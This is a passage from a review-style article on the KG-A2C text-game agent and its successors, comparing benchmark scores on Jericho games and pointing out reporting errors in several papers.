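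A second comparison, in *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020), puts DRRN clearly ahead of KG-A2C, with an average of 13.0% to 10.8%. The DRRN figure is too high because the paper lists TDQN's scores as DRRN's on *Inhumane*, *Omniquest*, *Snacktime* and *Temple*. These are the only four games on which TDQN had beaten DRRN, so the DRRN column gives the better of the two agents' scores for every game. With DRRN's own scores from the Jericho study, its average is 11.4%.

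| Game (maximum score) | TDQN | KG-A2C without mask | KG-A2C | DRRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pentari* (70) | 17.4 | 50.4 | 50.7 | 27.2 |
| *Detective* (360) | 169 | 141 | 207.9 | 197.8 |
| Zork1 (350) | 9.9 | 27 | 34 | 32.6 |
| *Library* (30) | 6.3 | 9.6 | 14.3 | 17 |
| *Omniquest* (50) | 16.8 | 5.4 | 3 | 5 |
| *Acorn Court* (30) | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| *Adventureland* (100) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.6 |
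| Average of all 28 games | 6.9% | 9.9% | 10.8% | 11.4% |

A gap of 0.6 points is too small to show which agent is better, particularly given the doubt about *Pentari*, but KG-A2C did not outperform all the agents of its time.

KG-A2C had a harder task than DRRN, because DRRN relies on the list of valid actions even after training, as Yao and colleagues point out.

KG-A2C's result is more impressive when compared with the gap that the Jericho study found between choosing commands and composing them. On these 28 games, DRRN, which chooses commands, led TDQN, which composes them, by 4.5 percentage points. KG-A2C also composes its commands, and it closed 3.9 points of that gap. The unmasked agent closed 3.1.

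## Extensions, rivals and use as a baseline from 2020 to 2026

Ammanabrolu's group published two papers in 2020 under the title *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, both aimed at KG-A2C's plateau of 34 points on Zork1. In the shorter one, a workshop paper, Ammanabrolu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the grue rather than the troll. The grue is a creature that kills anyone who explores the dark cellar under the trap door without a light. Picking up and lighting the lantern earns no points, so an agent that keeps dying in the dark has no way to learn that the lantern matters.

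### New ways to explore

The workshop paper changes only how KG-A2C explores. One variant, KG-A2C-chained, assumes it is stuck if its score hasn't improved for 35 steps. It then freezes the policy (the learned rule for choosing actions) that got it there and trains a new one from that point. If the new policy makes no progress, the agent backs up one step and tries again, up to 40 steps back.

The other variant, KG-A2C-Explore, adapts the Go-Explore algorithm. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached and restarts from them, favouring those with high scores. It distinguishes situations partly by their knowledge graphs.

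| Exploration method | Zork1 score with the graph | Zork1 score without the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34 | 32 |
| Chained | 41.8 | 11.8 |
| Go-Explore | 44 | 40 |

These results are better evidence that the graph helps than the 2020 ablations, at least for the chained agents. Chaining raised the score of the agent with a graph by nearly 8 points and lowered the score of the agent without one by 20. The graphless chained agent scored 11.8, barely more than the 10 points for entering the kitchen, so it probably froze a poor policy early and never recovered. With Go-Explore, the graph added only 4 points, the value of the painting. The experiment covered only one game, with five runs per agent. The graphless agents also lacked the mask, so the experiment can't separate the graph's benefit as memory from its benefit as a filter on words.

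### Building the graph by asking questions

The longer paper also changes how the agent builds its graph. Its agent, Q\*BERT, replaces OpenIE with a language model that answers a fixed set of questions after every move, such as "What is my current location?" and "What am I carrying?" Q\*BERT then turns the answers into triples. Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained the model on 221,453 question-answer pairs from Jericho games that they did not use for testing. Q\*BERT also gets a list of possible object attributes from the game engine, which KG-A2C didn't have.

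The model's answers exactly matched the correct ones 60% of the time on *Detective*, 40% on *Zork1* and 8% on *Deephome*.

Q\*BERT learned faster than KG-A2C but didn't score higher overall. Its average normalized score over the nine games in the paper was 26.6%, against 27.5% for KG-A2C. It did much better on *Detective* (246.1 to 207.9), slightly better on *Temple*, and worse on six of the other seven games, mostly by small margins. This fits the Zork1 ablations in the original KG-A2C paper, where the graph also affected learning speed more than final score.

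The larger gains came from MC!Q\*BERT, an agent that combines Q\*BERT with chaining. It earns a bonus whenever its graph gains a fact that the graph has never contained before. The bonus rewards the agent for picking up the lantern, because having it is a new fact even though the game awards no points. Tracking new facts also makes it easier to tell when the agent is stuck, because an agent still learning them may only need more time.

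MC!Q\*BERT's best scores beat KG-A2C's on six of the nine games and tied on three. On Zork1 it reached 41.6, but only 32 when Ammanabrolu and colleagues removed the bonus. The run in the KG-A2C transcript had earlier got past the grue, with 44 points, although they describe MC!Q\*BERT as the first learning agent to do so. MC!Q\*BERT got past it more consistently. Neither score requires getting past the troll.

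Chaining also assumes that the game is almost deterministic, which KG-A2C does not. The agent has to replay its frozen policies and arrive at the same place each time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues warn about this and recommend comparing agents only with others that make the same assumptions. By that standard, KG-A2C can be compared with Q\*BERT but not with MC!Q\*BERT.

### Splitting the graph into parts

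Xu and colleagues kept KG-A2C's decoders and mask but changed how the agent reads its graph. Their agent, SHA-KG, uses the whole graph and also divides it into four smaller ones: the connections between rooms, the objects in the current room, the objects the player is carrying, and everything not connected to "you".

SHA-KG then applies attention (learned weights, as in KG-A2C's graph network) in two stages. It first uses the full graph and the score to weight the four pieces of text, then uses the result to weight the smaller graphs. In one example from *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground*, the agent gives most weight to the room description and the graph of objects in the room, then chooses "lower implement", which earns points.

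SHA-KG beat KG-A2C on 16 of 20 games and tied on the other four. Using the correct maximum scores, it averages 19.4% of the maximum, compared with 15.1% for KG-A2C. About a third of the gain comes from *Detective*, where the score rose from 207.9 to 308. On *Zork1* it rose by half a point.

It is less clear why SHA-KG does better. Xu and colleagues tested versions that divided the graph differently, but the effects varied so much between games that they drew no simple conclusion about which division matters. The paper's NeurIPS reviewers agreed that the gains were real, but one objected to calling the process "reasoning" based on a few attention weights. The same reviewer noted that KG-A2C had played some games better without its mask and asked for a version of SHA-KG without one. Another asked how often OpenIE made mistakes, which is also relevant to KG-A2C because errors in its graph affect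 both its memory and its choice of words.

Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu's 2021 agent, HEX-RL, uses attention over its graph to explain each action by identifying the facts that most influenced the choice.

### Two rivals that don't use a graph

Yao and colleagues objected to KG-A2C's use of Jericho's list of valid actions in training. They argued that such agents need the list because they start with no knowledge of language and learn only from the game's rewards. To supply that knowledge, they built CALM by training the language model GPT-2 on 426 transcripts of people playing 590 text games, none of which were among their 28 test games. At each step, CALM proposes 30 commands, and a DRRN agent learns which to choose.

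In the living room of Zork1, CALM's proposed actions include "open case", "turn on lantern" and "move rug", which uncovers the trap door. CALM scored 30.4 on Zork1 without access to the list of valid actions, whereas KG-A2C had scored 0 when Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht removed that list.

CALM averaged 9.4% over 28 games, compared with 10.8% for KG-A2C. (The 69% improvement in the CALM paper's abstract is over NAIL.) Without *Pentari*, where CALM scored 0 and KG-A2C scored 50.7, CALM would have had the higher average. CALM beat KG-A2C on 11 games, lost on 10 and tied on 7, despite having less help from Jericho.

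Yao and colleagues also report that CALM beat both KG-A2C and DRRN on 8 of the 28 games, but their table shows 7 wins over both and a tie with DRRN on *Zork3*.

Knowledge of language wasn't enough by itself, since an agent that picked at random from CALM's proposals averaged 1.8%. Training GPT-2 only on the game transcripts, and not first on general text, reduced the full agent's average to 6.8%.

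Guo and colleagues used the same handicaps as KG-A2C but criticised how it reads observations. They argued that compressing everything it has seen into a single vector treats all past observations alike and adds noise. Their criticism describes the state vector fairly but overlooks the mask, which also carries information from earlier rooms.

The MPRC-DQN agent treats choosing a command as a reading comprehension test. A template such as "open _" is the question, the text on the screen is the passage, and the object that fills the blank is the answer. For memory, the agent looks up the two most recent past observations that mention an object in the current one.

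MPRC-DQN beat KG-A2C on 18 games, tied on 7 and lost on 3 (*Inhumane*, *Pentari* and *Zenon*), using 100,000 steps of play to KG-A2C's 1.6 million. Its biggest win, 85.4 to 9.2 on *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground*, is misleading because the agent found a loop that gives points indefinitely. Over the other 27 games, MPRC-DQN averaged 16.9% and KG-A2C 10.9%.

A version of the agent that reads only the current observation kept most of this improvement, averaging 16.4% on the same 27 games and doing slightly better on Zork1. In these experiments, how an agent matches commands to the current text seems to matter much more than how it remembers earlier rooms. This raises doubts about building an agent around a graph of everything it has seen.

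The papers report results on different sets of games, so their published averages are hard to compare. The averages below cover the 17 games that all the papers include, leaving out the one with the points loop.

| Agent | Help from the valid-action list | *Detective* | *Pentari* | Zork1 | Average of 17 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | None | 289.7 | 0 | 30.4 | 11.4% |
| KG-A2C | In training | 207.9 | 50.7 | 34 | 16.3% |
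| SHA-KG | In training | 308 | 51.3 | 34.5 | 20.0% |
| MPRC-DQN | Yes | 317.7 | 44.4 | 38.3 | 22.8% |

KG-A2C's lead over CALM is larger on the set of games Xu and colleagues chose than over all 28 games. Their set is the smallest, and it leaves out several games on which neither agent scored.

### KG-A2C as a baseline

Later researchers also used KG-A2C as a baseline outside Jericho. Atzeni, Murugesan and colleagues (2021), in *Case-based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on TextWorld Commonsense, a set of generated games about household tasks. It earned 86% of the available points on easy games, 62% on medium ones and 32% on hard ones. An agent that read only the text earned 88%, 60% and 30%, so the graph made little difference here either.

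Atzeni and colleagues then added a memory of past successes. When an action earns points, their system stores it along with the few actions before it and the part of the graph that was relevant to each. If a similar situation comes up later, the system reuses the stored command with the current objects. Otherwise, KG-A2C chooses the action. This raised KG-A2C's results to 95%, 66% and 40%. The text-only agent also improved, but it gained only 4 points on hard games, compared with 8 for KG-A2C.

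In this combined system, KG-A2C picks from a list of valid actions whenever the memory has nothing suitable. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how well KG-A2C's graph describes the game, but very little about its method of composing commands.

KG-A2C was still used as a baseline in 2026, when Khan, Nahim and Ju presented DRIFT in *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. DRIFT trains an agent on recorded play and then improves it through new play. On ten Jericho games, they report averages of 23.2% for DRIFT, 19.2% for KG-A2C and 12.6% for CALM.

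Khan and colleagues copied KG-A2C's scores from the CALM paper instead of rerunning the agent. Those scores average 10.8% over 28 games but 19.2% over Khan and colleagues' selection. The average is higher only because the selection includes *Pentari* and *Detective* and leaves out many games on which KG-A2C scored little or nothing. On the 18 missing games, its average is about 6%. The difference between 10.8% and 19.2% therefore does not reflect an improvement in the agent.

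DRIFT's lead over KG-A2C is also fragile. DRIFT's scores come from a single training run, while KG-A2C's are averages of five, and DRIFT chooses from the list of valid actions. Nearly all of the lead comes from *Zork3*, where DRIFT scored 2.5 out of 7 and KG-A2C scored 0. Without that game, DRIFT averages 21.8% and KG-A2C 21.3%.

Scores copied from earlier papers are a poor basis for such close comparisons. DRRN's scores from the Jericho study, for example, average 22.5% on *Deephome*, *Detective*, *Ludicorp*, *Pentari* and *Zork1*. Khan and colleagues quote a 2022 rerun by other researchers that averages 37.6% on the same games, and their own rerun, with far less training, averages 17.6%. KG-A2C's scores might change just as much if it were retrained under different conditions.

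The 2022 paper also introduced XTX, an agent that chooses from the list of valid actions. XTX scored 103.4 on Zork1, far above the score at which KG-A2C and its descendants stalled. It averaged 53.1% on the five games, compared with 30.4% for KG-A2C's published scores.

Another experiment by Khan and colleagues comes closer to the problem KG-A2C was built for, though it doesn't include KG-A2C. They removed the list of valid actions and had DRIFT fill Jericho's templates, choosing from at most 24 words at a time, taken from the current observation, the room description and the inventory. This limits the choice of words much as KG-A2C's graph mask does, but without a graph or any words from earlier rooms.

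DRIFT averaged 7.3% on the same five games under these conditions and scored 18.5 on Zork1. KG-A2C scored 0 there without the list, though DRIFT had first learned from recorded games. Khan and colleagues' version of CALM also scored 0 on Zork1, compared with 30.4 in the original paper. They trained it for 100,000 steps, while Yao and colleagues used a million, which may explain much of the difference.

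### Language models and planning

CALM used a language model to suggest commands and another agent to choose among them. *PriorZero* divides the work similarly but uses a newer model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and adds planning. The language model writes a neutral analysis of the situation, then rates the valid actions. A second network, trained to predict how the game responds, searches several moves ahead. The language model's ratings influence only the first move of each search, because later positions exist only as vectors, not text.

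The search network learns from the games that it and the language model play together, and its estimates of how well each action turned out then serve as feedback for training the language model.

*PriorZero* reached high scores sooner than UniZero, the same kind of planner without a language model, on *Acorn Court* and *Omniquest*, and finished with higher scores on *Detective* and *Zork1*. Simply prompting the language model to choose each action did badly on *Detective*, one of the easiest games in Jericho. That result comes from a single run with a 3-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence of how the much larger models of 2026 would do. *PriorZero* picks from Jericho's list of valid actions, so it never has to compose a command from a template.
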